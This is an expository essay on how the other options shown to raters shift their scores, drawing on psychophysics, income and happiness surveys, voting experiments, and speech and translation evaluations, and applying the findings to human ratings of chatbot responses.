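### Changed opinions or changed numbers

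When a response scores higher because the other responses are poor, the rater may think better of it or may express the same opinion with a higher number. In the previous section's model, the first is a change in uᵢ(x) and the second is a change in the scale. A single score isn't enough to tell which has happened.

Mellers and Birnbaum separated the two by having people judge differences between items as well as single items. They first asked 883 students to judge the darkness of small squares filled with dots. Each student saw eleven squares on one sheet. Six squares, with 12 to 90 dots, were the same for everyone. The other five were pale on some sheets and dark on others.

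The extra squares changed the gaps between scores. On the sheets with extra pale squares, the scores for 12 and 18 dots were further apart than those for 60 and 90 dots. On the sheets with extra dark squares, the reverse was true. Comparing scores across groups could even put squares in the wrong order. Some students estimated how many times darker each square was than the one with 12 dots. In one comparison, students with the pale sheet gave a square with 27 dots a higher estimate than students with the dark sheet gave a square with 40 dots, although every group gave the square with 40 dots the higher estimate of the two.

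Another 80 students then saw the same sheets but judged how much darker one square was than another. Students with the pale sheet and students with the dark sheet ranked these differences in largely the same order. If the pale sheet had made squares with 12 and 18 dots look more different than squares with 60 and 90, and the dark sheet had done the opposite, the two groups would have ranked those differences in opposite orders. Mellers and Birnbaum concluded that the other squares had changed how students used the numbers, without changing how dark each square looked.

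Mellers and Birnbaum got a different result when 157 students compared the darkness of dot patterns with the size of circles. Everyone saw the same circles, but the sets of dot patterns varied, and this time the other patterns in a set affected how dark a pattern seemed relative to a circle. Students judged a 27-dot pattern as darker when most of the others were paler, and a given difference between patterns had less effect on their judgments when the patterns covered a wider range. Their explanation is that people can't compare darkness with size directly, so they first judge each pattern against the other patterns and each circle against the other circles.

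Judging chatbot responses may be more like comparing dots with circles than dots with dots, because a rater may have to weigh different qualities against each other. Suppose response A is more accurate and response B is easier to read. Seeing several very inaccurate responses might make A's advantage in accuracy seem small, so that the rater prefers B. But none of these experiments used AI responses, and a rater who knows the subject well may have firm views about how much an error matters.

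Later work suggests that what people are shown can change more than how they use numbers. *The effect of stimulus frequency and range on category differentiation* describes an experiment in which people judged how similar stimuli were, without sorting them into categories. Perceived similarity differed depending on whether the stimuli came equally from two categories or 90% came from one. *How many calories were in those hamburgers again?* reports that the values people remember depend on how closely other values are packed around them. This could matter when a rater scores a long response after reading several others.

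The remedy depends on which of these changes has occurred. If raters have only changed how they use the numbers, each rater still puts the responses in the same order, and an analyst who knew how the scale had moved could undo the change. A project could also ask raters to compare responses directly, since the order of differences in the dot experiment stayed the same when the sheet changed. If a rater's opinion has changed, rescaling the scores will not recover the old opinion. Asking for a ranking won't help either, because the rater may now prefer B to A. The project would have to control which responses raters see together.

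### Responses seen alone or together

Showing each rater only one response prevents the other responses from influencing the score. The psychologist E. C. Poulton recommended this design for laboratory judgements. Mellers and Birnbaum objected that raters would still compare the item with something, and that each item might bring a different comparison to mind. Differences in scores between separate groups would then reflect differences in the raters' scales as well as differences between the items.

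In a 1999 paper on how to show that 9 is greater than 221, Michael Birnbaum randomly assigned people to rate the size of one number or the other. Birnbaum and Rouvere recount that 9 can get a higher rating than 221 when separate groups rate them, but not when the same people judge both. This is probably because 9 makes people think of single-digit numbers, of which it is the largest, while 221 makes them think of numbers in the hundreds, of which it is fairly small.

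Comparing the two groups' averages can make 9 appear greater than 221 even if nobody in the experiment believes it is. A similar error could arise in a chatbot project if one group of raters scored short answers to easy questions and another scored long answers to hard ones, because each group might judge the responses against others of the same type.

People who see an item alone may also lack the information they need to judge it well. Hsee (1996), in *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, asked 116 students how much they would pay for second-hand music dictionaries. One had 10,000 entries and looked new, and the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. Students who saw both offered more for the larger one. Among students who saw only one, those shown the new-looking dictionary tended to offer more. This second difference was not statistically significant by the usual standard, but the reversal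 as a whole was.

In a second experiment, 112 students at the University of Illinois at Chicago imagined hiring a programmer to work in a fictional language called KY. One candidate had written 70 KY programs and had a grade average of 3.0 on the university's five-point scale. The other had written 10 and had an average of 4.9. Hsee and colleagues later reported the average salaries students would offer.

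| Candidate | Both candidates seen | One candidate seen |
|---|---|---|
| 70 programs, grade average 3.0 | $33,200 | $26,800 |
| 10 programs, grade average 4.9 | $31,200 | $32,700 |

Hsee's explanation is that some features are hard to judge without a comparison. The students knew what a grade average of 3.0 meant, but most had no idea whether 70 programs was a lot. He checked this by asking those who had seen only one candidate how clear an idea they had of each figure, from 1 (no idea) to 4 (a clear idea). The average was 3.7 for grades and 2.1 for programming experience. Seeing a second candidate gave the students a way to judge programming experience.

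Hsee and colleagues use admission test scores to illustrate how different kinds of background knowledge should affect judgments. Suppose one applicant scores 610 and another 590, and different people assess each of them. Assessors who know nothing about the test will form much the same opinion of both. If they know that the average is 600, the first applicant will seem good and the second bad. If they know the range of scores, the applicants will seem further apart when it is 550 to 650 than when it is 400 to 800. This last case is the range effect again, but here knowing the range helps assessors understand what a score means.

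*The Evaluability Hypothesis* mostly concerns pairs of options, but *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations With Multiple Alternatives* (2017) reports two studies in which adding a third option changed the preference reversal. Results from raters who saw two responses therefore may not carry over to raters who saw four.

### When a changed score is a better score

Ratings should be independent of the other responses shown only if raters can learn nothing from those responses. In an experiment by Hsee (1998), people who saw only one set of dinnerware judged a set of 24 intact pieces more favourably than a set of 31 intact pieces and a few broken ones. The larger set contained the same 24 pieces plus seven more intact ones, and people who saw both sets preferred it. Comparing the sets led to better judgements, so a project that discarded such judgements to keep its scores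 stable would lose information.

The same is true of the earlier example, in which C's correct date for a battle shows the rater that B's date is wrong. A good response can also show what was possible. A rater might accept a chatbot's refusal to answer a medical question, then see another response that answers it safely and helpfully, and reasonably mark the refusal down.

Amartya Sen defended this kind of dependence in 1993. In one of his examples, a person would accept an acquaintance's invitation to tea, but might decline if offered a choice of tea or cocaine, having learned something about the host. In another, a guest takes an apple when the bowl holds two but leaves the last one out of politeness. The tea example applies more easily to chatbot ratings, since a rater who gives a high score isn't taking anything from anyone.

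Sen's examples show that a rational person's preferences can depend on the options available, but not that every such change is rational. Widening the range of responses in a set can lower a good response's score without giving the rater any new reason to think less of it.

Side-by-side comparison can also draw attention to differences that won't matter later. In an experiment by Max Bazerman, George Loewenstein and Sally White, people imagined settling a dispute with a neighbour. One settlement gave them $600 and the neighbour $800, and another gave each side $500. Of those who compared the two, 75% found the unequal settlement more acceptable. When people rated the settlements one at a time, 71% rated the equal one more acceptable. The comparison made it obvious that equality would cost them $100, but someone living with the settlement might think more about the neighbour's $800.

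Chatbot users usually see one response at a time. A rater who sees two may favor the one with eight examples over the one with six, although a user would have been equally satisfied with either. Seeing responses together is probably better for checking facts, but separate ratings may predict user satisfaction better because they are closer to actual use, provided that the raters share a scale.

A project could test whether a response gives raters information or only changes their scale. In the battle example, it could tell other raters the correct date without showing them C. If they mark B down as much as the raters who saw C did, C probably lowered the score by exposing the error. The project could also ask the original raters to score B again in a new set without C. B's score should stay low if they learned the date from C, but recover if C only changed their scale.

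## Evidence from panel surveys and voting experiments

Respondents in surveys and mock elections may have firmer standards than participants in laboratory experiments, because they are judging their own lives and politicians they have known about for years. Laboratory participants mostly judge things they have no stake in, such as dots or imaginary job applicants.

Writers who hold that people always judge by comparison sometimes cite *The Relativity of Utility*, a Dutch study of income by van De Stadt, Kapteyn and van De Geer (1985). They used the first two waves of an annual panel survey, which returns to the same people each year, to test whether people judge an income only against what they are used to and what others earn. The data fitted that view, but the researchers couldn't rule out that judgements are partly relative and partly absolute. The study concerns income rather than candidates,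 and nobody in it rated a list of options that grew or shrank.

### How people's standards follow their incomes

A companion chapter by the same researchers, *The Impact of Changes in Income and Family Composition on Subjective Measures* (Kapteyn, van de Geer and van de Stadt, 1985), explains their method and applies it to interviews with the main breadwinners of 616 Dutch households in March of 1980, 1981 and 1982. One question asked which after-tax family incomes the respondent would call very bad, bad, insufficient, sufficient, good and very good. This reverses the usual rating task, because the respondent is given the grades and fills in the incomes.

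The researchers spaced the six grades evenly between 0 and 1, from 1/12 for "very bad" to 11/12 for "very good", and fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers. The curve shows the income that person would score at 0.5. If this midpoint rises from 30,000 to 33,000 guilders and the curve keeps its shape, the person gives every income a lower score than before.

In their model, people score an income by its rank among all the incomes they have noticed, including their own. This is like range–frequency theory with all the weight on rank, except that the comparison set is in the person's memory. Leaving family size aside, the midpoint income M follows

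ln M = constant + Σₛ (1 − r)rˢ × [v ln Yₛ + (1 − v) ln Zₛ].

Here Yₛ is the person's own income s years ago, and Zₛ is the typical income at that time among the people they compare themselves with. The weight on their own income is v, and r measures how slowly they forget.

Kapteyn and colleagues estimated r at 0.37 and v at 0.67. The latest year therefore counts for nearly two thirds of the total, and people's own incomes count about twice as much as other people's. If one person's income rises permanently by 10%, the midpoint rises by about 4% at first and 6.6% in the end, so higher standards cancel about two thirds of the gain. If everyone's income rises by 10%, the midpoint eventually rises by 10% as well, and nobody's score is better than before.

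But that last result is built into the model, because Kapteyn and colleagues assumed that judgements are wholly relative, with the weights on own and other incomes adding up to 1. They then estimated how quickly standards change. Their evidence on other people's incomes is also indirect, because they grouped respondents by education, age and employment instead of asking whom they compared themselves with. The estimates did not rule out that these groups had no effect on whom people compared themselves with.

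Because people's standards adjust slowly, it is hard to tell whether they are wholly relative or partly absolute. Another question asked for the lowest income on which the family could make ends meet. According to the model, this minimum settles at 70% of the reference group's median income if incomes are steady, 63% if they grow by 2% a year, and 55% if they grow by 5% a year. Someone who compared a fast-growing country with a stagnant one might therefore conclude that standards rise less than incomes, when they are only lagging behind.

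Earlier researchers had disagreed on this point. For decades, the polling company Gallup asked Americans how much a family of four needed to get along. Rainwater found that the answers rose in proportion to median income, while Kilpatrick found that they rose more slowly. Kapteyn and colleagues suggest that a change in the pace of economic growth could explain Kilpatrick's result.

A chatbot rater's standards may depend on past experience in a similar way, so that someone who has read excellent responses for months expects more from the next one. This would mainly distort comparisons between models rated at different times, because the rater would apply the same higher standard to all responses in a single comparison set.

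### Happiness on a changing scale

The Dutch respondents compared incomes with whatever they happened to remember. In *Intrapersonal and Social Comparison Determinants of Happiness* (1989), Smith, Diener and Wedell instead supplied the values for comparison. They showed 158 students at the University of Illinois a set of test scores or tips and asked them to rate from 1 to 11 how satisfied they would be with six of them. Some students saw mostly low values and others mostly high ones, over the same range. Students were more satisfied with a given result when most of the others were low, and the difference was largest for results near the middle.

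Another group saw mostly high values from a lower range, with an average four points lower for test scores. For results in corresponding places, this group's average ratings differed by only 0.11 from those of the students who saw the higher range. A result's position in the set mattered much more than its actual value. The researchers found no difference between test scores and tips, although position might be expected to matter more for test scores, which mean little unless you know how others did.

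The instructions may have encouraged this, because Smith and colleagues asked students to rate each result in light of all the others. A student who followed the instructions had to use a relative scale. The other results also had less effect when they belonged to other students than when they were supposed to be the student's own.

Long-running happiness surveys face a related problem. Many ask people to rate their lives from 0 to 10, sometimes on a ladder from the worst possible life to the best. Average answers in many countries have stayed flat for decades while incomes have grown. Economists call this the Easterlin paradox, after Richard Easterlin, who argued that people get used to better conditions and so feel no happier. Another explanation is *rescaling*, in which people do feel happier but have raised their standard for a 7.

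In the shift-and-stretch model, adaptation changes a person's opinion, uᵢ(x), and rescaling changes the shift aᵢ or the stretch bᵢ. Prati and Senik (2026), in *Is It Possible to Raise National Happiness?*, call the two explanations "observationally equivalent" and say no study has definitively separated them. They ask instead what the history of happiness would look like if people had rescaled.

Prati and Senik's method uses people's memories of past happiness. Suppose someone reports a 6 in 2000 and another 6 in 2010, but then looks back and rates their life in 2000 a 4. If the memory is accurate, a 6 on the old scale equals a 4 on the new one, so the person's life has improved even though the reported score has not. They applied this method to American surveys from 1959 to 2008, allowing for some errors of memory, and found that corrected life satisfaction rose roughly in parallel with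 income per person. The closeness of the match depended on the kind of rescaling they assumed.

In Ukraine, average reported life satisfaction was the same in 2023 as in 2018, but the corrected figure fell sharply after the Russian invasion. In newer surveys, most respondents said that what they meant by 0 or 10 had changed to some extent. Life events explained 1.5 to 2 times as much of the variation in corrected happiness as in reported happiness.

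However, people may misremember. Easterlin thought that they judge their past happiness by their past circumstances, so someone who was poorer in 2000 assumes they were less happy then. In that case the old 6 was right, not the remembered 4. The same mistake could make corrected happiness follow life events more closely, because people would be using those events to reconstruct how they had felt.

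Contributors to the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, have proposed other tests. *Shifts in subjective well being scales* describes research in which people picked the graph that best matched how their happiness had changed over their lives. Their choices closely matched the patterns in their earlier survey answers. The post argues that people either kept the same scale and remembered well, or changed scale and misremembered in a way that hid the change, and that the first is much more likely. But a choice between a few simple graphs, such as a flat line and a rising one, could miss gradual changes in scale.

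*Some evidence that people aren't getting happier over time* describes a test that doesn't depend on memory. If people have become happier but rate their happiness more strictly, those who give a low score now are less unhappy than those who gave the same score in the past. The link between low scores and what people do when they are unhappy should therefore weaken over time.

This debate is about change over years or decades. None of these surveys added options to a list, so they can't show whether a longer list changes people's scores.

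### Four presidential candidates or nine

*Comparing Voting Methods* (Igersheim, Durand and colleagues, 2022) describes a survey taken just before the 2016 US presidential election. The Center for Election Science, which campaigns for approval voting, designed the survey, and 2,347 American adults gave usable answers. A random half judged four candidates: Hillary Clinton, Donald Trump, the Libertarian Gary Johnson and the Green Jill Stein. The others judged the same four plus Bernie Sanders, Ted Cruz, Michael Bloomberg, Evan McMullin and Darrell Castle.

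Each person filled in several ballots in random order. They scored each candidate from 0 ("Worse") to 5 ("Better") on one ballot and selected every candidate they wanted on another. In a final question, they rated from 0 to 5 how much they honestly wanted each candidate to win, regardless of the candidate's chances.

| | Score, 4 listed | Score, 9 listed | Honest wish, 4 listed | Honest wish, 9 listed | Approval, 4 listed | Approval, 9 listed |
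|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinton | 2.33 | 2.32 | 2.20 | 2.11 | 50.1% | 39.8% |
| Trump | 1.89 | 2.00 | 1.75 | 1.77 | 42.0% | 33.7% |
| Johnson | 1.59 | 1.50 | 1.30 | 1.07 | 20.7% | 12.2% |
| Stein | 1.30 | 1.21 | 1.03 | 0.78 | 11.5% | 5.1% |

When the list of candidates grew, average scores barely changed, but approval fell for all four original candidates. The order of these four stayed the same under both methods. Sanders won the longer contest on scores, with an average of 2.72, so he was not a spoiler, since a spoiler is by definition a losing candidate.

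The small changes in average scores are all within sampling error. This counts against the most extreme relative scale, on which voters always give their favourite a 5. When respondents could choose only one candidate, 48% picked Clinton from the list of four and 31% from the list of nine. If the roughly 16% of respondents she lost had all lowered her score from 5 to 3 because they now saw someone they liked better, her average would have fallen by about a third of a point, which the experiment would have detected. If they had lowered her score only to 4, her average would have fallen by 0.16, which could easily go undetected in a sample of this size.

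Many voters also didn't use the full scale for the candidates listed. Only 15% of the scores on the shorter list were fives, or about 0.6 per ballot, so at least four voters in ten gave nobody a 5. Baujard, Igersheim and Lebon (2021), in *Some regrettable grading scale effects under different versions of evaluative voting*, describe how such a voter might imagine one absolutely good candidate and one absolutely bad one, and place the real candidates between them. As long as the imagined candidates stay the same, adding real ones doesn't change the other candidates' scores.

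Igersheim and colleagues also report that the two groups used the scores from 0 to 5 in similar proportions, and that the average score over all candidates was 1.77 on the short list and 1.78 on the long one. They take this as evidence that scores don't depend on the list. The evidence is weak, because the long list included five other people, and voters who graded every list on a curve would also produce similar proportions on both. The scores of the four candidates who appeared on both lists are a better test.

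On the honest question, the averages for two of those four did fall, Johnson's by 0.23 and Stein's by 0.25, both more than three standard errors. Clinton's and Trump's hardly changed, possibly because voters had clearer opinions of them. A 2016 Gallup poll found that two thirds of Americans didn't know who Johnson and Stein were, and in Beattie and Baron's laboratory experiment, changing the range affected only unfamiliar items. The wording may also matter, since how much someone wants Stein to win can reasonably depend on whether Sanders is available.

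Respondents mostly gave candidates higher scores on the ballot than when asked for their honest scores, and those who gave Clinton an honest 5 raised Sanders's score the most. Igersheim and colleagues read this as mild strategic voting, in which voters exaggerate their support for candidates on their own side. Chatbot raters largely lack this motive, so the honest scores may be a better guide to chatbot ratings than the ballot scores.

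### Why approval fell

Voters could have approved of Sanders without dropping anyone they had approved of before, but many didn't. Exactly one candidate was approved by 74% of respondents on the short list and 49% on the long list. For people who pick only one, an approval ballot is the same as an ordinary vote, and every new candidate can take support from the old ones. About 39% of respondents approved of Sanders, and nearly half of those didn't approve of Clinton. Some of them would probably have approved of her if he had not been listed.

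This is consistent with voters raising their approval threshold when better options appear. The same respondents filled in both ballots, so they could keep their scores fairly steady while becoming more selective about whom to approve. If a project asks raters whether each response is acceptable, their answers may therefore depend more on the other responses shown than scores would, though this experiment didn't involve AI responses.

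Igersheim and colleagues conclude that the four candidates lost similar amounts of approval on the long list, between 6 and 10 percentage points each. The proportional losses differed much more, with Clinton and Trump each losing about a fifth of their approvals, Johnson two fifths and Stein more than half. The candidates stayed in the same order because the gaps between them were large. Clinton led Trump by 8 points on the short list and 6 on the long one, and a closer contest might have had a different winner.

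Other electorates may behave differently. In similar experiments alongside French presidential elections, 11% to 26% of participants approved of just one candidate. In Edwin Koc's 1984 experiment with 300 Pennsylvania college students, adding or removing an important candidate changed approval of the others by amounts that depended on the candidate and the contest.

### What an unchanged average can hide

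Each respondent in the 2016 experiment saw only one list, so the results show changes in average scores but not in individual ones. Suppose 20 of 100 voters lower Clinton from 5 to 4 because Sanders is now on the list, and another 20 raise her from 0 to 1 because the list now includes someone they like even less. Her average stays the same although 40 people have changed their scores. These changes would not affect her result in that election, since only the total counts. But a different extra candidate might affect only one of the two groups, which would change her average.

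The long list added candidates from both sides. Sanders could lower Clinton's scores among voters on the left, and Cruz could lower Trump's among voters on the right. The experiment therefore didn't test the more dangerous case, in which an extra option mainly changes how voters on one side use the scale. Separate lists adding only Sanders or only Cruz would have come closer to testing it.

Respondents with the short list also knew who was missing. Sanders and Cruz had campaigned for months, and a voter could easily compare Clinton with Sanders without seeing his name. The two groups may therefore have compared each candidate with much the same rivals, which would keep the scores stable even if every voter used a relative scale. A rater who sees two chatbot responses, however, can't compare them with a third they haven't seen.

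The main reason for caution in applying the result to AI feedback is that voters had spent months or years forming opinions of Clinton and Trump, whereas a rater sees each chatbot response for the first time and may spend only a few minutes on it. New responses are therefore more like Stein, a minor candidate, than Clinton. However, experienced raters may have steadier standards for responses than voters have for minor candidates.

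Repeated ratings from the same people would show whether individual changes were cancelling out in the averages. The LISS panel, an online survey of Dutch households, has asked its members about political parties over many years, and the Netherlands regularly gains and loses parties. A researcher could check whether the gap between each member's scores for two established parties widens or narrows when a new party is added to the questionnaire.

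It still wouldn't show that the longer list caused the change. Surveys add a party because it has become important, and its rise can change what people think of its rivals. A farmer who starts to prefer a new rural party may have good reason to think less of the party that used to represent farmers. Political events may also change members' views in the year between the old questionnaire and the new one.

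The timing of a change in scores could help a little in identifying its cause. If the new party was in the news well before it was added to the questionnaire, and scores for the other parties changed only when it was added, the change in the list would be the more likely cause. A stronger test would show the new party to a random half of the panel and leave it out for the other half in the same week. Because the panel already has each member's earlier scores for the old parties, this would combine the random lists of the 2016 experiment with a record of individual changes. Without such a split, repeated party ratings can show how steady people's scores are, but they can't isolate the effect of changing the list.

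### How the numbers on the ballot affect the result

In 2016, the type of ballot affected the results even when the candidates were the same. Excluding ties, 56% of respondents with the long list scored Sanders above Clinton, but only 49% ranked him above her. Part of this difference may arise because different people had ties on the two ballots.

Baujard and colleagues tested smaller changes during the first round of the 2017 French presidential election. In Strasbourg, 1,016 people who had just voted agreed to fill in an experimental ballot. Each received one of four scales at random: 0 to 2, −1 to 1, 0 to 3 or −1 to 2. The first two scales have three steps and the others have four, so a voter who cared only about the number of steps would score every candidate exactly one point lower on the −1 to 1 scale than on the 0 to 2 scale.

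The table gives average scores for five of the eleven candidates, after adding one point to the scores from scales that start at −1.

| | 0 to 2 | −1 to 1 | 0 to 3 | −1 to 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jean-Luc Mélenchon | 1.22 | 1.21 | 1.57 | 1.79 |
| Benoît Hamon | 1.09 | 1.28 | 1.48 | 1.74 |
| Marine Le Pen | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| François Asselineau | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.26 | 0.48 |
| Jacques Cheminade | 0.14 | 0.37 | 0.25 | 0.49 |

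Negative numbers helped candidates whom few voters knew. Asselineau and Cheminade finished just behind Le Pen on the scale from 0 to 3, but well ahead of her on the scale from −1 to 2. On the three-step scales, the leader changed from Mélenchon to Hamon, but this may be due to chance because the contest was close and each scale had only about 250 ballots.

The likely reason is that 0 means different things on the two kinds of scale. Voters who disliked Le Pen gave her the lowest score available on either scale. Voters who knew nothing about Cheminade were often willing to give him a 0 but not a −1, so he got the lowest score only when the scale started at 0. Including −1 therefore raised Cheminade's scores but hardly affected Le Pen's, so the effect isn't a shift in the earlier sense.

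The way blanks were counted could have produced the same pattern. In earlier French experiments, a candidate left blank received a 0, which put unknown candidates above the bottom of any scale with negative numbers. In 2017, Baujard and colleagues told voters that a blank would count as the lowest score, so unknown candidates could score higher only if voters gave them a higher number.

A similar problem could affect chatbot ratings if raters can't judge a response, for example because they don't understand the medical topic. On a scale from −2 to 2 they may choose 0, while on a scale from 0 to 4 some may choose 0 and others 2. Adding two points to ratings on the first scale to combine the datasets would then treat the same lack of opinion as different judgements of quality. No experiment in Strasbourg tested this, but it would be easy to check.

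The number of steps on the scale also matters. At Hérouville in Normandy, 661 people filled in an approval ballot and a scale from either 0 to 3 or 0 to 5. Baujard and colleagues found signs that longer scales can disadvantage divisive candidates relative to little-known ones. They also found that longer scales give voters unequal influence. On an approval ballot, everyone who separates two candidates does so by one point. On a scale from 0 to 5, a strategic voter can give them 5 and 0, while someone describing a moderate preference gives them 3 and 2, so the strategic voter has five times as much influence on that comparison.

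## Evidence from ratings of machine translation, speech and chatbot answers

Researchers who build speech and translation software have collected scores from human raters since the 2000s. Because the systems they test change almost every year, their records show two ways that the other systems in a test can affect a system's result. Raters may score it differently, or analysts may calculate a different result from the same scores.

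### Synthetic voices judged beside better ones

In most tests of synthetic speech, listeners hear one sample at a time and rate it from 1 to 5. The average rating is called the *mean opinion score*, and developers often quote it as if it measured quality on a fixed scale.

In *Back to the Future*, Le Maguer, King and Harte (2022) returned to the 2013 edition of the Blizzard Challenge, an annual speech synthesis competition. They took the best voice from each of three older technologies and had new listeners rate these alongside four newer systems that used neural networks. The older voices scored a full point lower than in 2013. They kept their original order, but a statistically significant difference between two of them disappeared. Listeners in 2022 had also grown used to better synthetic voices in daily life, which may explain part of the fall. According to *Innovative Research Sheds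 Light on Limitations of Popular Evaluation Metric*, a page from the Irish research centre ADAPT, the same researchers later ran four experiments and found that including worse systems affected scores, as did including better ones.

Cooper and Yamagishi (2023), in *Investigating Range-Equalizing Bias in Mean Opinion Score Ratings of Synthesized Speech*, changed the set of voices more systematically. In an earlier test, 304 listeners had rated 187 systems, including some recordings of real people. Cooper and Yamagishi reused samples from that test in four new ones, which kept roughly the best half, quarter, eighth and sixteenth of the systems. They recruited 200 native English speakers, each of whom took part in only one of the new tests.

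| Systems in the test | Largest fall in any system's score | Significantly different pairs among the top 11 | Rank correlation with the original order of the top 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 187 (original) | | 2 | |
| 93 | 1.05 | 11 | 0.83 |
| 46 | 1.11 | 17 | 0.68 |
| 23 | 0.89 | 25 | 0.63 |
| 11 | 1.28 | 25 | 0.31 |

A rank correlation of 1 means that two orders are identical, and 0 means that they are unrelated.

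Cooper and Yamagishi attribute the falls to *range-equalising bias*, the tendency of listeners to use the whole scale however good or bad the samples are. In the original test, nobody gave a 1 to any sample from the top eleven systems. When listeners heard only those eleven systems, they gave many samples a 1. High ratings were still much more common than low ones, so listeners seem to have judged each sample partly against the others and partly against standards they already had, as in the salary experiments.

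Some of the fall could have other causes. No new group rated all 187 systems, so the new scores can only be compared with those from the original test, which had different listeners. If the new listeners had simply been stricter, though, the best voices would have lost points too, and several of them gained slightly. Cooper and Yamagishi also chose the top systems by their original scores, so a system that had scored well by chance would probably do worse the second time. With about 300 ratings per system, that might explain only about a tenth of a point of the 1.28-point fall.

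The order of the top eleven changed considerably (correlation 0.31). However, the original test had found a significant difference in only two of the 55 possible pairs, and both pairs kept their order. The original order of the other pairs may have been mostly chance, so the change isn't good evidence that removing weak voices reverses real differences.

The narrower tests may have come closer to the true order. In the test with 93 systems, listeners' ratings showed eleven significant differences among the top eleven, compared with two in the original test, even though each system received fewer than half as many ratings. The wide range of quality in the original test had pushed the good voices' scores close together near the top of the scale. Leaving out weak models can therefore help a project separate several strong ones, as long as nobody compares the resulting scores with those from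 another test.

Researchers do compare mean opinion scores across papers. Cooper and Yamagishi point out that Tacotron 2, a speech system from Google, scored 4.53 in a 2018 paper, 4.20 in a 2020 paper and 3.01 in a 2022 paper. These figures show how much a supposedly absolute score can vary, but they don't measure the effect of having better systems in the same test, because the listeners, sentences and technical set-up differed.

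### Later tests with fixed comparison samples

The advice to researchers is now stricter. *Good practices for evaluation of synthesized speech* (Cooper, Le Maguer and colleagues, 2025) tells reviewers that mean opinion scores from different papers or listening tests can't be compared meaningfully. Researchers who want to show that their system beats an existing one should include the existing system in their own test instead of quoting its published score.

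Another approach is to give listeners fixed points of comparison. In a MUSHRA test, each listener hears several versions of the same recording side by side, including the original and a deliberately poor version called an *anchor*. In an older experiment that Cooper and Yamagishi summarise, the scores still depended on how many good and bad samples were in the test, even when the anchors stayed the same. Changing how listeners use the original recording can also change the scores. *Rethinking MUSHRA* (2024) describes a version of the test designed to stop listeners from marking voices down just for differing from the original. With this version, the best Tamil system scored much closer to the original than before, but the ranking of the systems was consistent with the earlier tests.

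*MUSHRA-1S* (Lechler and Balić, 2025) tested codecs, which compress speech for transmission and then reconstruct it, with paid listeners recruited online. Each listener heard one codec at a time beside the original and an anchor, so nobody compared two codecs directly. At least six listeners scored each of 100 recordings.

A codec called ESC scored higher than one called Stablecodec when the anchor was speech from the Opus codec at 6 kilobits per second. Lechler and Balić repeated the tests of both codecs and got the same order. When they changed the anchor to Opus at 9 kilobits per second, which sounds better, Stablecodec scored higher than ESC. In standard MUSHRA tests, where listeners heard the codecs side by side, Stablecodec scored higher with either anchor.

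This resembles a spoiler, since an anchor is a sample that nobody expects to win. But Lechler and Balić replaced the anchor instead of adding or removing one, and they collected the scores in separate tests. They also rescaled each recording's scores to align the original and the anchor with their scores in the standard test. Rescaling can't be the whole explanation, because ESC also had the advantage in ordinary ratings from 1 to 5, which they didn't rescale.

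Lechler and Balić suspect that the particular distortions in the poorer anchor caused the reversal. But because the ordinary ratings had no anchor beside each sample, Lechler and Balić leave the pattern unexplained and call for further study. However, the listeners who gave those ratings also heard a sample of Opus at 6 kilobits per second as an attention check. Hearing it may have made them more alert to a flaw that Stablecodec shared. In that case, the anchor would have changed their opinion of Stablecodec, not just their use of the scale.

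The choice of systems can also affect software that learns from ratings. *Advancing Speech Quality Assessment Through Scientific Challenges and Open-source Activities* (2025) describes a 2024 contest in which teams tried to predict the scores from Cooper and Yamagishi's narrower tests without new training data. Several teams beat the baseline, but their predictions were much less accurate than for the original ratings. According to the paper, this is a sign of how hard it is to rank good systems. It could equally mean that a predictor trained on ratings of one set of systems has learned a scale that listeners don't use for another. A reward model trained on scores could have the same problem.

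### How standard scores changed translation rankings

In the speech tests, results change mostly because listeners give different scores, whereas the clearest reversals in machine translation come from how analysts process the same scores.

WMT, an annual conference on machine translation, runs a competition in which people judge the entries. Until 2016, its official results came from annotators who ranked five translations of the same text. The organisers knew that this was unfair to a system often compared with a human translation, and generous to one often compared with a poor competitor. In 2017, WMT switched to *direct assessment*, in which an annotator scores one translation at a time from 0 to 100. One aim was to stop a system's competitors from affecting its result.

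Knowles (2021), in *On the Stability of System Rankings at WMT*, showed that competing systems were again affecting each other's scores. Some annotators are stricter than others, so WMT converted all ratings to standard scores, normally using each annotator's own average and standard deviation. On one of its annotation platforms, however, it used the average and standard deviation of a single batch of about 100 translations.

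Knowles illustrates the difficulty with batches of four translations. In a batch scored 25, 50, 50 and 75, a score of 50 becomes a standard score of 0. In a batch scored 0, 25, 50 and 75, it becomes 0.39, and in a batch scored 25, 50, 75 and 100, it becomes −0.39. These adjustments are right if the annotators differed in strictness, but wrong if they were equally strict and one batch happened to contain a terrible translation and another an excellent one. Unless the annotators judged some of the same translations, the scores aren't enough to determine which is the case.

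To see how much this mattered, Knowles rebuilt 46 rankings from WMT's real scores from 2018 to 2020, with one language pair per ranking. She then deleted all scores for certain translations and recalculated the standard scores. The table shows how many rankings had a change in the order of the remaining systems.

| Scores deleted | Sentences judged in isolation (21 rankings) | Sentences judged within documents (25 rankings) |
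|---|---|---|
| Human translations | 4 | 18 |
| Lowest-ranked system | 4 | 18 |
| Highest-ranked system | 0 | 17 |

Each deletion left the annotators' original scores for the remaining systems unchanged, so ranking by plain averages would have kept those systems in the same order. The conversion to standard scores therefore caused all of these reversals.

Rankings based on documents were less stable because of how WMT filled the batches. When annotators judged isolated sentences, almost every batch contained translations from every system. From 2019, many annotators instead read a whole document translated by one system and scored it sentence by sentence. Documents often had more than ten sentences and competitions often had ten or more systems, so many batches could not fit a document from every system.

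In the 2019 English-to-Lithuanian competition, the human translation appeared in 29 of the 44 batches that included a system called MSRA-MASS-c, but in only 19 of the 44 that included one called online-A. An excellent human translation raises the average of a batch and so lowers the standard scores of everything else in it. This put MSRA-MASS-c at a disadvantage in about 1.5 times as many batches as online-A. In the shift-and-stretch model, standard scores give each batch its own shift, and the shifts don't cancel when some systems are missing from the batch.

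Deleting scores also leaves less data, which could itself make a ranking less stable. Knowles therefore ran another simulation that kept every score but divided those of the human translations by 1.25, 1.5, 2, 4 or 10. This imitates replacing an excellent competitor with a mediocre or terrible one. The document rankings were again less stable than the sentence rankings, although large divisors changed some sentence rankings too.

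In the 2020 English-to-German competition, the system AFRL originally finished slightly ahead of PROMT_NMT. Knowles then divided the human scores by several different numbers, leaving the judgements of the two systems unchanged. AFRL was significantly better with a divisor of 1.25 or 1.5, but PROMT_NMT was significantly better with a divisor of 2. With 4 or 10, PROMT_NMT was still ahead, but not significantly.

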